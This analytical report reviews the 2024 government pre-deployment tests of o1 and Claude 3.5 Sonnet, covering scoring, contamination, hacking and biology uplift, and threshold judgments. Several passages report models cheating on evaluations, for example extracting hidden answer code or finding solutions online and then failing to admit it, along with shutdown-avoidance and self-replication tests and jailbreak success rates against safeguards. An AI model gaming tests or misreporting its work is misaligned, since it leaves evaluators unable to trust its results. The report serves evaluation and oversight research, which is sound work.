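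A classification error matters more. UK AISI lists Bugged Tools, on which the early o1 did very badly, as a general reasoning task. But the published software engineering averages, 50% for o1 and 67% for the upgraded Sonnet, can be reproduced only by counting Bugged Tools as a software task. Without it, the averages are 54% and 66%, and the gap shrinks from 17 points to 12. Counting it as general reasoning would put o1 about six points behind o1-preview in that category, compared with a published gap of one point.

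### Did the models already know the answers?

Contamination would inflate the scores. A model may have seen a task's solution during training, or an agent may find it during the test. Cybench, LAB-Bench and MLAgentBench are all public, and many old hacking challenges have solutions online.

In the Sonnet round, UK AISI compared its public hacking tasks with private ones written by experts. The model did slightly worse on the private tasks, which is consistent with some contamination. UK AISI judged that its qualitative conclusions held whether or not there was contamination, but warned that the comparison was highly uncertain because there were few tasks and the two sets differed in content. The o1 report has no such comparison, so how much memory contributed to o1's Cybench score remains unknown.

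The evidence is better on whether models found solutions during a test. In November 2025, CAISI published an audit of its past test transcripts, using a language model to search them and people to confirm each case. On Cybench, GPT-5 had found solutions online in three instances and OpenAI's o3 in one. CAISI detected none for GPT-4o or either version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (it calls the upgraded version Sonnet 3.6). It does not list o1 among the models with no detected cases, and it does not say whether the transcripts came from the 2024 rounds. It also warned that its tool could miss cases.

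Still, o1 probably gained little from looking up answers. The audit found successful look-ups only in newer, more capable models. In a related check, every model, including o1, tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, but no guess was right.

The scores are still open to some doubt, because models of the 2024 generation were evidently able to take shortcuts that testers left open. CAISI discovered that agents had found a solution string in a configuration file in its copy of Cybench, but it did not say which agents. On a different hacking benchmark, o1 and GPT-4o both passed the automatic scoring by producing the required effect without exploiting the intended weakness. GPT-4o did this by overwhelming a server with random data.

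The agents may have been able to look up solutions to some MLAgentBench tasks online. US AISI gave them internet access so that they could install software, and some tasks had public leaderboards. CAISI later found that o3 had used similar access on a software benchmark to look up how other people had fixed the same problem. Neither 2024 report mentions a check for this on MLAgentBench.

### Which conclusions hold

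The finding that o1 performed about as well as the reference models holds if it means that the tests detected no general difference, but it does not show that the models were equal. On the paired Cybench results, o1's lead could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. A large general lead is unlikely, since o1 trailed the upgraded Sonnet on UK AISI's easier hacking tasks and on software engineering. A difference of five or ten points in either direction would fit the data, and the faults in the tested version of o1 add to the uncertainty.

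The biology results are more reliable where the tests had more questions. With 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences, a model's sampling error is about two points at most, so the large gain from giving Sonnet Python tools is not due to chance. With 33 cloning questions, the error is nearly nine points, so o1 matched the human experts only approximately. The experts' scores are also estimates, because the experts could skip questions and US AISI credited them with the success rate of a random guess on each one they skipped. An expert who can rule out one wrong option would do better than that, so the adjustment probably makes the experts look slightly weaker than they were.

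The safeguard results are the most robust, because the effects were so large. For its main attack on the upgraded Sonnet, UK AISI read at least 80 of the responses that its automatic grader had marked as compliant, and agreed with the grader on more than 90% of them. Even if one in ten of those marks was wrong, compliance on a single try would fall only from 77.8% to about 70%.

US AISI's grader was less precise. It matched the staff score exactly on 32 of 50 test responses and came within one point on 47. It tended to score higher than staff, giving 25 responses a four or five, compared with 21 from staff. US AISI had also tuned the grader on those same 50 responses, so it may agree with staff less well on new ones. The reported share of responses scoring four or five, at least half under each published jailbreak, could therefore be a little too high. But without a jailbreak, 98% of responses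 received the lowest score, so grading error could not plausibly account for the whole difference.

### Scoring problems in later evaluations

Evaluators have since improved their statistics. In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose explicit models that separate the sources of variation in scores and estimate how difficult each question is. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wants to correct practices such as leaving assumptions hidden and failing to quantify uncertainty properly.

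Such a statistical model would have suited Cybench, where 33 of 40 challenges were too easy or too hard to distinguish between the AI models. But it can only estimate the effects of things the testers varied. If they try only one agent design, they can't calculate how much another would have changed the score.

In July 2026, NIST also announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This should prevent contamination, in which models learn the answers in training, but it does not stop an agent from exploiting a fault in the test environment.

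That second problem has grown much worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

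| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It based its view that the model was not far beyond the state of the art on the general trend in AI and on other scores that OpenAI had shared with it. One scoring decision changed METR's result more than twentyfold, whereas the known scoring problems in the 2024 rounds moved results by a few points or, at worst, tens of points.

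UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it had checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. When staff asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit it. UK AISI now reads transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, an improvement on 2024, when staff left some unread. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results.

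CAISI warns that spot checks of transcripts may miss rare behaviour and that reading every transcript can take too long, so it recommends using AI tools to help. UK AISI uses such a tool, but cautions that the tool may miss cases and that more capable models may become harder to catch.

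## Did the tests measure what matters for harm?

The tests measured skills that an attacker would find useful, but not how much a model helps a person cause harm. The institutes listed most of the gaps in their tests. The gaps matter more for biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work, than for hacking, where an agent carries out the break-in itself. Experiments since 2024 suggest that a model's score on biology questions poorly predicts what a novice can do with it in a laboratory.

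### Hacking: the middle of an attack

UK AISI divides hacking into nine skill areas, and its tasks covered six: finding weaknesses, exploiting them, working with networks, working with operating systems, planning attacks, and carrying them out. It listed social engineering (tricking people into giving access), malicious code and knowledge of critical national infrastructure as not assessed. The o1 report is inconsistent about malicious code, because US AISI and UK AISI also mention two tasks that tested it.

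US AISI's Cybench tasks were narrower, since they mainly test finding and exploiting weaknesses. The institute suggested that future tests could cover malware, attacks on publicly known weaknesses, research on a target organisation, and spreading through a network undetected. Together, the institutes mostly tested the middle of an attack and left out much of what comes before, such as choosing a target and deceiving its staff, and much of what comes after.

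The test format partly explains these omissions. A program can check a flag, but a test of social engineering needs somebody to deceive. UK AISI wrote that uplift studies and probing by experts might suit such areas better. Social engineering is still probably the most serious omission. An attacker who gets a password by email doesn't need a technical weakness, and the models of 2024 could already write a convincing email, so low scores on hard technical tasks don't rule out this risk.

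The tasks were also easy by professional standards. Most were at the two lowest levels of UK AISI's skill scale, only two required an expert, and none required the skill of a state-level attacker. UK AISI said automated tests at that level are inherently difficult to prepare because state-level attackers use so much skill and money.

This gap made little difference in 2024. In the first round, every model failed all three tasks at practitioner level or above, so they would almost certainly have failed state-level tasks too. The gap matters more for later models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI puts the best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks at about 50%, up from under 9% in late 2023. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. It has also added simulated networks, like those it used for Claude Mythos Preview, to test whether models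 can carry out a whole attack.

A hacking score is closer to harm than most test scores, because an agent that finds a flag has broken into something. But the target was built with a weakness, and nobody was defending it. UK AISI also warned that its tasks might not match how attackers at each skill level work.

### Software development and loss of control

The institutes said they tested software skills because these affect the pace of AI progress, and because a model that can't attack anything itself might help somebody build one that can. But none of US AISI's nine machine-learning tasks involved building anything harmful. US AISI also dropped four of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench because they came with little or no starter code, so the agent would have had to spend much of its time getting a first version to work. That was practical for a short test, but starting from scratch is a large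 part of real development.

UK AISI came closest to testing for loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human direction, in a second-round group of tasks called Avoid Shutdown. The agent had to make sure that a program wrote a certain value to a file after the agent had stopped running, even if an adversary tried to prevent it, for instance by ending the agent's processes. On single attempts, o1 succeeded 11% of the time, o1-preview 2% and the upgraded Sonnet 21%. With ten attempts, the success rates were 57%, 21% and 71%.

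UK AISI counted these results as software engineering and did not comment on them. The agent was following instructions, so a success shows skill rather than a wish to avoid shutdown. By 2025 the institute was reporting separately on self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. The success rate on those tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although UK AISI describes them as simplified versions of what a model would have to do in the real world.

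### Safeguards: compliance is not the same as help

The second round had no safeguard tests. In the first round, some of UK AISI's requests to Sonnet concerned chemical and biological weapons, fraud and cybercrime, so they came closer to real misuse than anything in the capability tests.

For the requests that asked only for an answer, UK AISI's grader recorded whether Sonnet complied, but not whether its answer was correct. UK AISI's attack barely affected Sonnet's accuracy on difficult science questions, but a model can be good at science in general and still give bad instructions for a particular crime. UK AISI later acknowledged that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

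The agent tests did measure quality, scoring how well Sonnet carried out harmful multi-step tasks. UK AISI's attack raised the average score from 5.8% to 70.6%. The tests used imitation tools, such as a fake search engine, that made the tasks easier than real crimes. There is no comparable figure for o1, so the two governments' public evidence covers what o1 could do but not how easily a user could get it to do something harmful.

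### Biology: questions about ordinary laboratory work

LAB-Bench has 1,967 public questions in eight sets. US AISI's main test used five of those sets, with 1,166 questions. The table compares the models with PhD-level experts. For the sequence and cloning sets, the experts had tools and the models had Python tools.

| Question set | Questions | Subject | Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
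| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequences | 600 | Reading and manipulating DNA and proteins | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
| Cloning | 33 | Planning how to cut and join pieces of DNA | Worse | Worse, but level when voting |
| Protocols | 108 | Troubleshooting and changing procedures | Worse | Worse |
| Figures | 181 | Reading figures in papers | Worse | Worse |
| Tables | 244 | Reading tables in papers | Level | Level |

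US AISI considered the first three sets the most relevant to risk. It ran the other three LAB-Bench sets, which include questions about databases and the scientific literature, only in a side experiment without tools.

US AISI had good reason to choose LAB-Bench. Models already did about as well as experts on many tests of textbook knowledge, so another small gain there would have revealed little, and LAB-Bench's practical questions come closer to testing what limits an attacker. However, more than a third of its questions are about figures and tables, which are tidier than real laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, warns that benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

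US AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons. It wrote that it had looked only at practical research, not at help with "unequivocally risky activities". UK AISI might have covered some of this in the biology findings it withheld. In the published results, weapons appear only among the harmful requests to Sonnet, and nobody reported whether its answers were correct.

### The same questions without answer options

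In the o1 round, US AISI tested whether multiple choice flattered the models. It took five types of sequence question, with 40 questions of each type, and removed the answer options. It chose types with a single correct answer so that a program could still mark them:

- identifying an amino acid in a protein that a DNA sequence encodes
- counting the stretches of DNA that could encode proteins of a certain size
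- giving the length of the piece of DNA that a copying reaction would produce
- giving the lengths of the fragments left after an enzyme cuts the DNA
- counting those fragments

o1 and the reference models generally did worse without the options. The exception was counting fragments, where o1 and several others did about equally well in both formats. After reading the logs, US AISI suggested that options hardly help there, because a model either finds the places where the enzyme cuts or does not.

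Guessing alone would make a model score higher on multiple-choice questions than on the same questions without options. If a model knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it will score on average 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%, on multiple choice and 50% without the options. It can raise its multiple-choice score further by ruling out some of the options.

But part of the drop came from off-by-one errors. On one question, o1 gave fragment lengths of 50, 876 and 74, when the correct lengths were 49, 876 and 75. Both sets add up to 1,000, so o1 had placed both cuts one position too far along. It had probably found the right places and miscounted. With options to choose from, it could have noticed the mismatch and picked the nearest answer.

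How much such a slip matters depends on the work. A standard laboratory test of fragment size would not distinguish 49 units of DNA from 50. In a gene, however, cells read DNA three units at a time, so one extra unit can make them misread everything after it.

Most limits of the 2024 tests, such as brief access to the models and simple agents, made the models look weaker than they were. The multiple-choice format made them look stronger, at least on these questions, because it gave them a list of options containing the right answer, which somebody asking a model for help would not have.

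### The rule for expert-level scores

US AISI wrote in both reports that multiple-choice tests are useful mainly when a model falls far short of experts. When a model matches or exceeds them, testers need other methods to learn whether it helps with real work. The institute recommended uplift studies in which people carry out practical tasks in a laboratory.

Sonnet met this condition on sequences and tables, and o1 met it on tables and, with voting, on cloning. Neither report includes an uplift study, and neither institute seems to have published one on either model since. In the o1 report, US AISI wrote that without such data it remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities might translate into real-world risks. The critics can therefore say that the institutes stopped testing when, under their own rule, they should have continued.

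This is a fair complaint about what is missing, but it is weak evidence that Sonnet was dangerous. Sonnet beat the experts on questions such as finding the length of a DNA fragment, which ordinary software can calculate. Without the Python tools, it did much worse than the experts, and its main contribution was to operate the software. The skill that worried the Center for AI Policy could save an attacker some time, but the attacker would also need to join the DNA correctly and make the experiments work, and Sonnet did worse than the experts on questions about both.

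The institutes also had no time for a laboratory study before release, since a serious one takes months to prepare and run. They could have run one afterwards.

UK AISI's later results strengthen the objection. According to its trends report, models first beat PhD-level biologists on the institute's open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024 and first beat experts at troubleshooting experiments in the middle of that year, both before the upgraded Sonnet came out. These dates may refer to when the models were released, so UK AISI could have learned of the results later. The report also says that models first wrote workable laboratory protocols in late 2024, around the time of the two joint rounds, though it does not name the models.

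On US AISI's multiple-choice protocol questions, by contrast, Sonnet and o1 both scored below the experts. The two institutes tested similar skills with different questions and experts, and US AISI's results, published in 2024, were the more reassuring.

### Uplift at a computer

Later studies have compared novices with and without AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems, including LAB-Bench. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written tasks, alternating between AI models and the internet alone. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the coding tasks. Most of them did a single task, either with AI models or with the internet alone.

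The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. That comparison is uneven, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while novices had up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The group tested was also small, however many questions they answered.

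The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) reports that on a virology troubleshooting test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone between 55% and 61%. The novices evidently failed to get, or to recognise, many of the correct answers the models could give. Testing a model alone, as in 2024, can therefore overstate how much the model would help a beginner.

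UK AISI found a similar effect on planning, though planning an experiment is different from carrying it out. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that step directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their trial, the largest public experiment of this kind, randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. All 153 had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates.

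All participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups.

The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that carried only a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three tasks in the core sequence were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

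Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial therefore cannot rule out that AI makes a novice much less likely to succeed, or that it more than doubles the chance.

The interval is so wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

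Other results favoured the AI group:

- In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, which falls just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- A model that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers chose after seeing the low completion rates, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

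Together, these results suggest a modest benefit that was usually too small for a novice to finish. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by the companies whose models the trial tested. Hong and colleagues write that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### Why the models did not help more

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation.

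But the models also gave bad advice in the laboratory. In the DNA assembly task, they often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. They made these basic errors even though the researchers had chosen them partly for their high scores on protocol and cloning questions, two of the subjects that US AISI tested in 2024.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND have reanalysed the trial's transcripts. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans conclude that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also find that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. If wrong answers held the novices back, newer models should help more, but only another trial could show how much.

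UK AISI reports more success in its own laboratory studies, saying that novices can succeed at hard tasks with a model's help and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell task. The two results are difficult to compare because UK AISI has not published the figures behind its claim, and because people who use a model more may also be more careful workers.

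Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

The trial suggests that the uplift study missing in 2024 would probably have found little effect. Most of the models in the trial were newer and more capable than the upgraded Sonnet and o1, but they did not measurably increase the number of novices who finished. This inference applies only to beginners, because a trained biologist could spot a wrong reagent and ask again, and might have gained more from a 2024 model than any of the trial's participants did from a 2025 one.

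## Could the testers have judged the models against a threshold?

In 2024 the testers had enough evidence to say that a model had reached a given level of skill, but seldom enough to say that it had not. They also had no agreed threshold to judge against. Anthropic and OpenAI each had their own, and each published a verdict on its own model.

### What a threshold judgment needs

A threshold judgment is easier to make than a verdict on safety, because the tester doesn't have to estimate how many people would misuse the model or how much harm they would do. It still needs four things:

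- a level that the tester writes down before the test, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the scores
- a test whose result bears on that level
- an allowance for under-elicitation, meaning the skill that the testers failed to bring out
- somebody entitled to act on the result

The allowance works like this. Suppose the threshold is a score of T, the model scores S, and the testers think better elicitation could add up to m points. Then:

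- if S ≥ T, the model has reached the level
- if S + m < T, the model is below the level
- otherwise, the test has not settled the matter

Testers need m only to clear a model. A model that has already scored T has reached the level whatever else they missed.

Suppose the threshold for hacking had been solving half of UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks. Sonnet solved 5 of 14, or 36%, in the first round. It would have been below the threshold with an allowance of ten points, but the result would have been inconclusive with an allowance of 20. A month later Sonnet scored 46%, so ten points would have only just covered the increase. Because there were just 14 tasks, the 36% also has a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 65%, which includes the threshold.

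Testers can estimate m by trying harder on some tasks and measuring the gain. Anthropic's 2024 *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded Sonnet reports such a gain on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. When Anthropic improved the prompt and raised the limit from 15 steps to 50, the success rate rose by about half, from 14.9% to 22%. The gain varied across groups of tasks, and one group's score fell, though within the margin of error. An allowance taken from one test may therefore be wrong for another.

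Showing that a model is below a threshold also takes enough hard tasks. In the first round, Sonnet failed all three tasks at practitioner level or above. A model with a success rate of p on such tasks would fail three in a row with probability (1 − p)^3, so at the usual 5% level three failures rule out only success rates above about 63%. To rule out a success rate of 20%, the testers would have needed 14 failures in a row, since 0.8^14 is about 4%.

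US AISI and UK AISI mention that Sonnet solved a practitioner-level task, "trading game", in the second round. One success doesn't show that a model is as good as a practitioner. But if the institutes had written in November that Sonnet could not solve tasks at that level, they would have had to withdraw the statement in December.

### What existed in late 2024

Governments had agreed on the kinds of danger they wanted thresholds for, but not on the thresholds themselves. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 28 international partners accepted that frontier models should not have some capabilities without appropriate mitigations. They named offensive capabilities relating to chemical and biological weapons, and the potential ability to evade human oversight. In November, when the Sonnet report came out, UK AISI was still working with others to "flesh out specific thresholds".

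UK AISI had a usable scale of hacking skill, but it had not set the level at which a model would become a concern.

UK AISI had also published a template for making an argument about a threshold on 14 November 2024, five days before the Sonnet results. The template covered an "inability" argument, which claims that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such arguments form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context. The institutes made no inability argument for Sonnet or o1. One would have been hard to make for o1, because UK AISI had written that it could not assess the model's capability ceiling.

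Nobody outside the companies was entitled to act on a result, since neither institute was a regulator.

The institutes could have used the developers' thresholds instead of setting their own. Both companies had policies on how capable a model could become before it needed stronger protection. The institutes could have reported whether their results were consistent with each company's rating of its own model, without claiming that the model was safe or having power over its release. Neither joint report includes such a comparison.

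### The developers' own verdicts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has four categories (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action) and four risk levels, from low to critical. Staff run tests, called indicators, that each point to a level, and the company's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. If a score reaches a threshold or seems close to one, the group examines the evidence further. Under the framework, OpenAI can continue developing a model rated high after mitigations but cannot release it.

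OpenAI rated o1 medium overall. The most detailed evidence concerned biology, and it was mixed:

| Test | o1 | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers on biological threats, compared by 46 biologists | Preferred for accuracy in 75% of comparisons | Preferred in the rest |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up, multiple choice | Between the two expert scores | 57% (median), 80% (consensus) |
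| Finding errors in laboratory protocols, open-ended | Below both expert scores | 42% (median), 57% (consensus) |
| BioLP-Bench, a similar published test | 33–34% | 38.4% |

The comparison with experts in the first row used a version of o1 that lacked the safety training for launch. The experts had internet access, and OpenAI drew their answers from the three best for each question, so the expert baseline was strong.

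OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which met its medium threshold. It considered the risk limited because these experts already know a great deal. OpenAI had direct evidence that o1 could help experts. Six biologists used it for a week on questions about biological threats, and all found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered. OpenAI also wrote that o1 could not enable non-experts to create a threat, since this takes hands-on laboratory skill. That claim rested on reasoning, as none of the biology tests listed in the system card put novices in a laboratory. The 2025 laboratory trial later gave it some support.

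Specialists from Signature Science, a company that does national security work, then looked for help with designing new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 of their 34 scenarios medium and the other 12 low.

On nuclear and radiological weapons, experts rated 32 of 42 conversations low and ten medium, after further reviewers lowered four initial ratings of high. OpenAI used no classified information and wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would need the US Department of Energy. A government tester could have learned things in this area that a company could not, but neither joint report covers it.

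OpenAI rated o1's hacking risk low because the model did "not sufficiently advance real-world vulnerability exploitation capabilities". o1 solved 13% of OpenAI's professional-level challenges and 45% of US AISI's, but the system card gives no score that would have meant medium, so readers can't tell whether the higher figure should have changed the rating. OpenAI was more specific about persuasion, which it rated medium. Human judges found o1's arguments more persuasive than a randomly chosen person's about 80–90% of the time, and OpenAI would have counted more than 95% as clearly superhuman.

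OpenAI gave a caveat much like the institutes', calling its results a lower bound because more prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability. It still gave a rating, so the caveat alone doesn't prevent testers from judging a model against a threshold, although it makes a low rating less reassuring.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns AI Safety Levels (ASL), and a model that reaches certain capabilities needs the stricter ASL-3 protections. Anthropic judged that the upgraded Sonnet did not need them in any domain. It had tested three areas:

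- In chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, staff ran automated knowledge tests, measured how far the model helped non-experts and probed it by hand.
- In cybersecurity, they used a range of Capture the Flag challenges.
- In autonomy, they used software engineering tasks as an early sign of more worrying skills.

Anthropic found stronger capabilities in every area but published neither the scores from these tests nor the cut-offs. It called its evaluations comprehensive, but also wrote that the model had not triggered the full evaluation protocol in its policy, so the decision apparently rested on less than that protocol.

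The most detailed reasoning concerned Sonnet's new ability to operate a computer through the screen. Anthropic argued that this might help novices run hacking scripts, but that people who depended on this help probably lacked the other knowledge needed to pose an extreme threat. Outsiders can assess that argument but not the main verdict.

The table sets the three testers side by side.

| What a judgment needs | The two institutes | OpenAI on o1 | Anthropic on Sonnet |
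| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level fixed in advance | None agreed | Four risk levels per category | ASL-3 |
| Test that bears on it | Partly for hacking, weakly for biology | Tests for each category | Tests in three areas, scores unpublished |
| Allowance for under-elicitation | A general warning | A general warning, and closer review near a threshold | Better elicitation than before, no margin given |
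| Somebody entitled to act | No | Yes | Yes |

### The nearest the institutes came to a verdict

UK AISI came closest to judging a model against a threshold when it assessed Sonnet's safeguards. The institutes' joint report gives UK AISI's view that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests. The standard here is reliable protection against a determined person, and Sonnet plainly fell short of it under UK AISI's attack, so better attacks would only have confirmed the judgment.

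The standard was loose, however, because UK AISI did not say how determined the actor had to be or what success rate would count as reliable. In the same report, US AISI suggested recording the time and information needed to build a jailbreak, which would show who could build one.

A simpler standard, that a new model's safeguards should be no weaker than its predecessor's, would have given a mixed result. The upgraded Sonnet resisted two of UK AISI's known attacks better than the June version did, but it complied more often under another. In Anthropic's tests without jailbreaks, it correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts, down from 96.4%. But it also wrongly refused only 5.3% of harmless prompts, down from 11.0%, which was an improvement for ordinary users.

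UK AISI also found that o1 could solve challenges "up to cybersecurity apprentice level difficulty" in finding and exploiting weaknesses. In planning and carrying out attacks, o1 was competent at the non-expert level and completed nothing harder, though UK AISI said it could not draw strong conclusions from those tests. These findings place o1 on a scale of skill, and would have been threshold judgments if UK AISI had said beforehand which level mattered.

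US AISI remained uncertain what o1's biology abilities meant for real-world risk, though OpenAI had rated the same model medium risk less than two weeks earlier. Both testers used the same 108 protocol questions, US AISI with answer options and OpenAI without them, and o1 did worse than the experts on both versions.

The difference arose mainly because OpenAI had asked about biological threats directly and US AISI had not. US AISI was right to be uncertain given its own evidence, but it could still have commented on OpenAI's published rating, for example by saying whether any of its results contradicted it.

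### The case for naming a threshold, and against

If a government tester names no threshold, the developer chooses the threshold, designs the tests and interprets the scores, all while it has a product waiting to launch. Outsiders might want a second opinion because, according to Stein-Perlman, companies mostly failed to explain how their results supported their conclusions. In 2024, however, the government testers provided scores that readers were not supposed to take as a sign of safety.

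A fixed threshold also detects gradual change. The institutes mostly compared each model with others already on the market, so a long series of small gains would never cause concern. If every new model scored three points more than the last, each would look roughly on par with its predecessor, but after ten such gains the total increase would be 30 points. The best models' steep rise on UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks since 2023 shows how large the total increase can become.

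The opposite danger is false assurance. A clean result from a weak test is little evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but the public would probably take it to mean that the government had cleared the model. Companies also have an interest in mentioning official tests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic referred to the institutes' work in their documents without giving its results.

A badly chosen threshold can also cause false alarms. If the institutes had decided to warn the public about any model that matched experts on part of LAB-Bench, Sonnet's sequence and table scores would have triggered a warning. But its advantage on the sequence questions came largely from running ordinary software.

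As a compromise, testers could name capability levels that would trigger a warning but never certify that a model is below them. The objection about false assurance would then be much weaker, because a warning rests on a skill the testers have seen. Readers would still soon learn to treat the absence of a warning as a pass, but testers could reduce that problem by reporting how likely their tests were to detect the capability.

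On balance, the institutes could reasonably have set warning levels for hacking, where UK AISI had a scale and a success means an actual break-in. Biology test scores were too weakly linked to harm to set a sensible level, unless UK AISI's unpublished findings were much better evidence than US AISI's. Neither model would have triggered a warning under a cautious hacking threshold, such as reliable success at practitioner level. The threshold would have been useful for later models, because the public could have checked their results against a level set before any model reached it.

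### Government findings since 2024

The disclaimers continued in December 2025, when UK AISI published its trends report. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that the trends report was not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today".

Findings on individual models have become more concrete, though. In April 2026, UK AISI called Claude Mythos Preview a "step up" over earlier frontier models. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports a 73% success rate for the model on expert-level hacking challenges. BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks* quotes UK AISI's conclusion that the model was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once it had network access.

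The words "at least" make this a lower bound, as in 2024, but this one supports a claim about a kind of attack. The institute also acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders, and Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Three months later the two governments used almost the same sentence about Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing-based company Moonshot AI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It also did not gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks of an exploit-writing benchmark, where the best models succeeded in 20 on average. UK AISI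 and CAISI still concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems when directed to do so and given initial access.

In practice, finishing The Last Ones once now seems to work as a threshold, although neither assessment presents it that way. Mythos Preview's three successes and Kimi K3's one led to the same conclusion. Such a threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, because a model that succeeds once in ten attempts could easily have failed all ten. The institutes might then have had no grounds for their conclusion about Kimi K3.

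They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations during the tests. The comparison with American models needs care because the testers had switched off those models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure their full capabilities.

The timing was better than in 2024. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which nobody could recall them. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, in time to inform that decision, but they called their results preliminary and gave no opinion on whether Moonshot should go ahead. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and other companies can now run the model on their own computers.

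UK AISI's September 2026 warning about GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks compared the model with earlier OpenAI models. A comparison can show that things are getting worse, but it does not set a rate of attacks above which a developer should hold back a model. In October, UK AISI described the technical practices it thinks AI developers most urgently need, which is closer to saying what companies should do than anything in the 2024 reports.

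METR was more willing to make a judgment about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Although it did not trust its own time-horizon estimates, it explained why it still thought the model was not far beyond the state of the art. US AISI could have written something similar about o1's biology capabilities. But METR's judgment also compared the model with other models instead of a fixed level of danger, and it relied partly on evidence from the developer.

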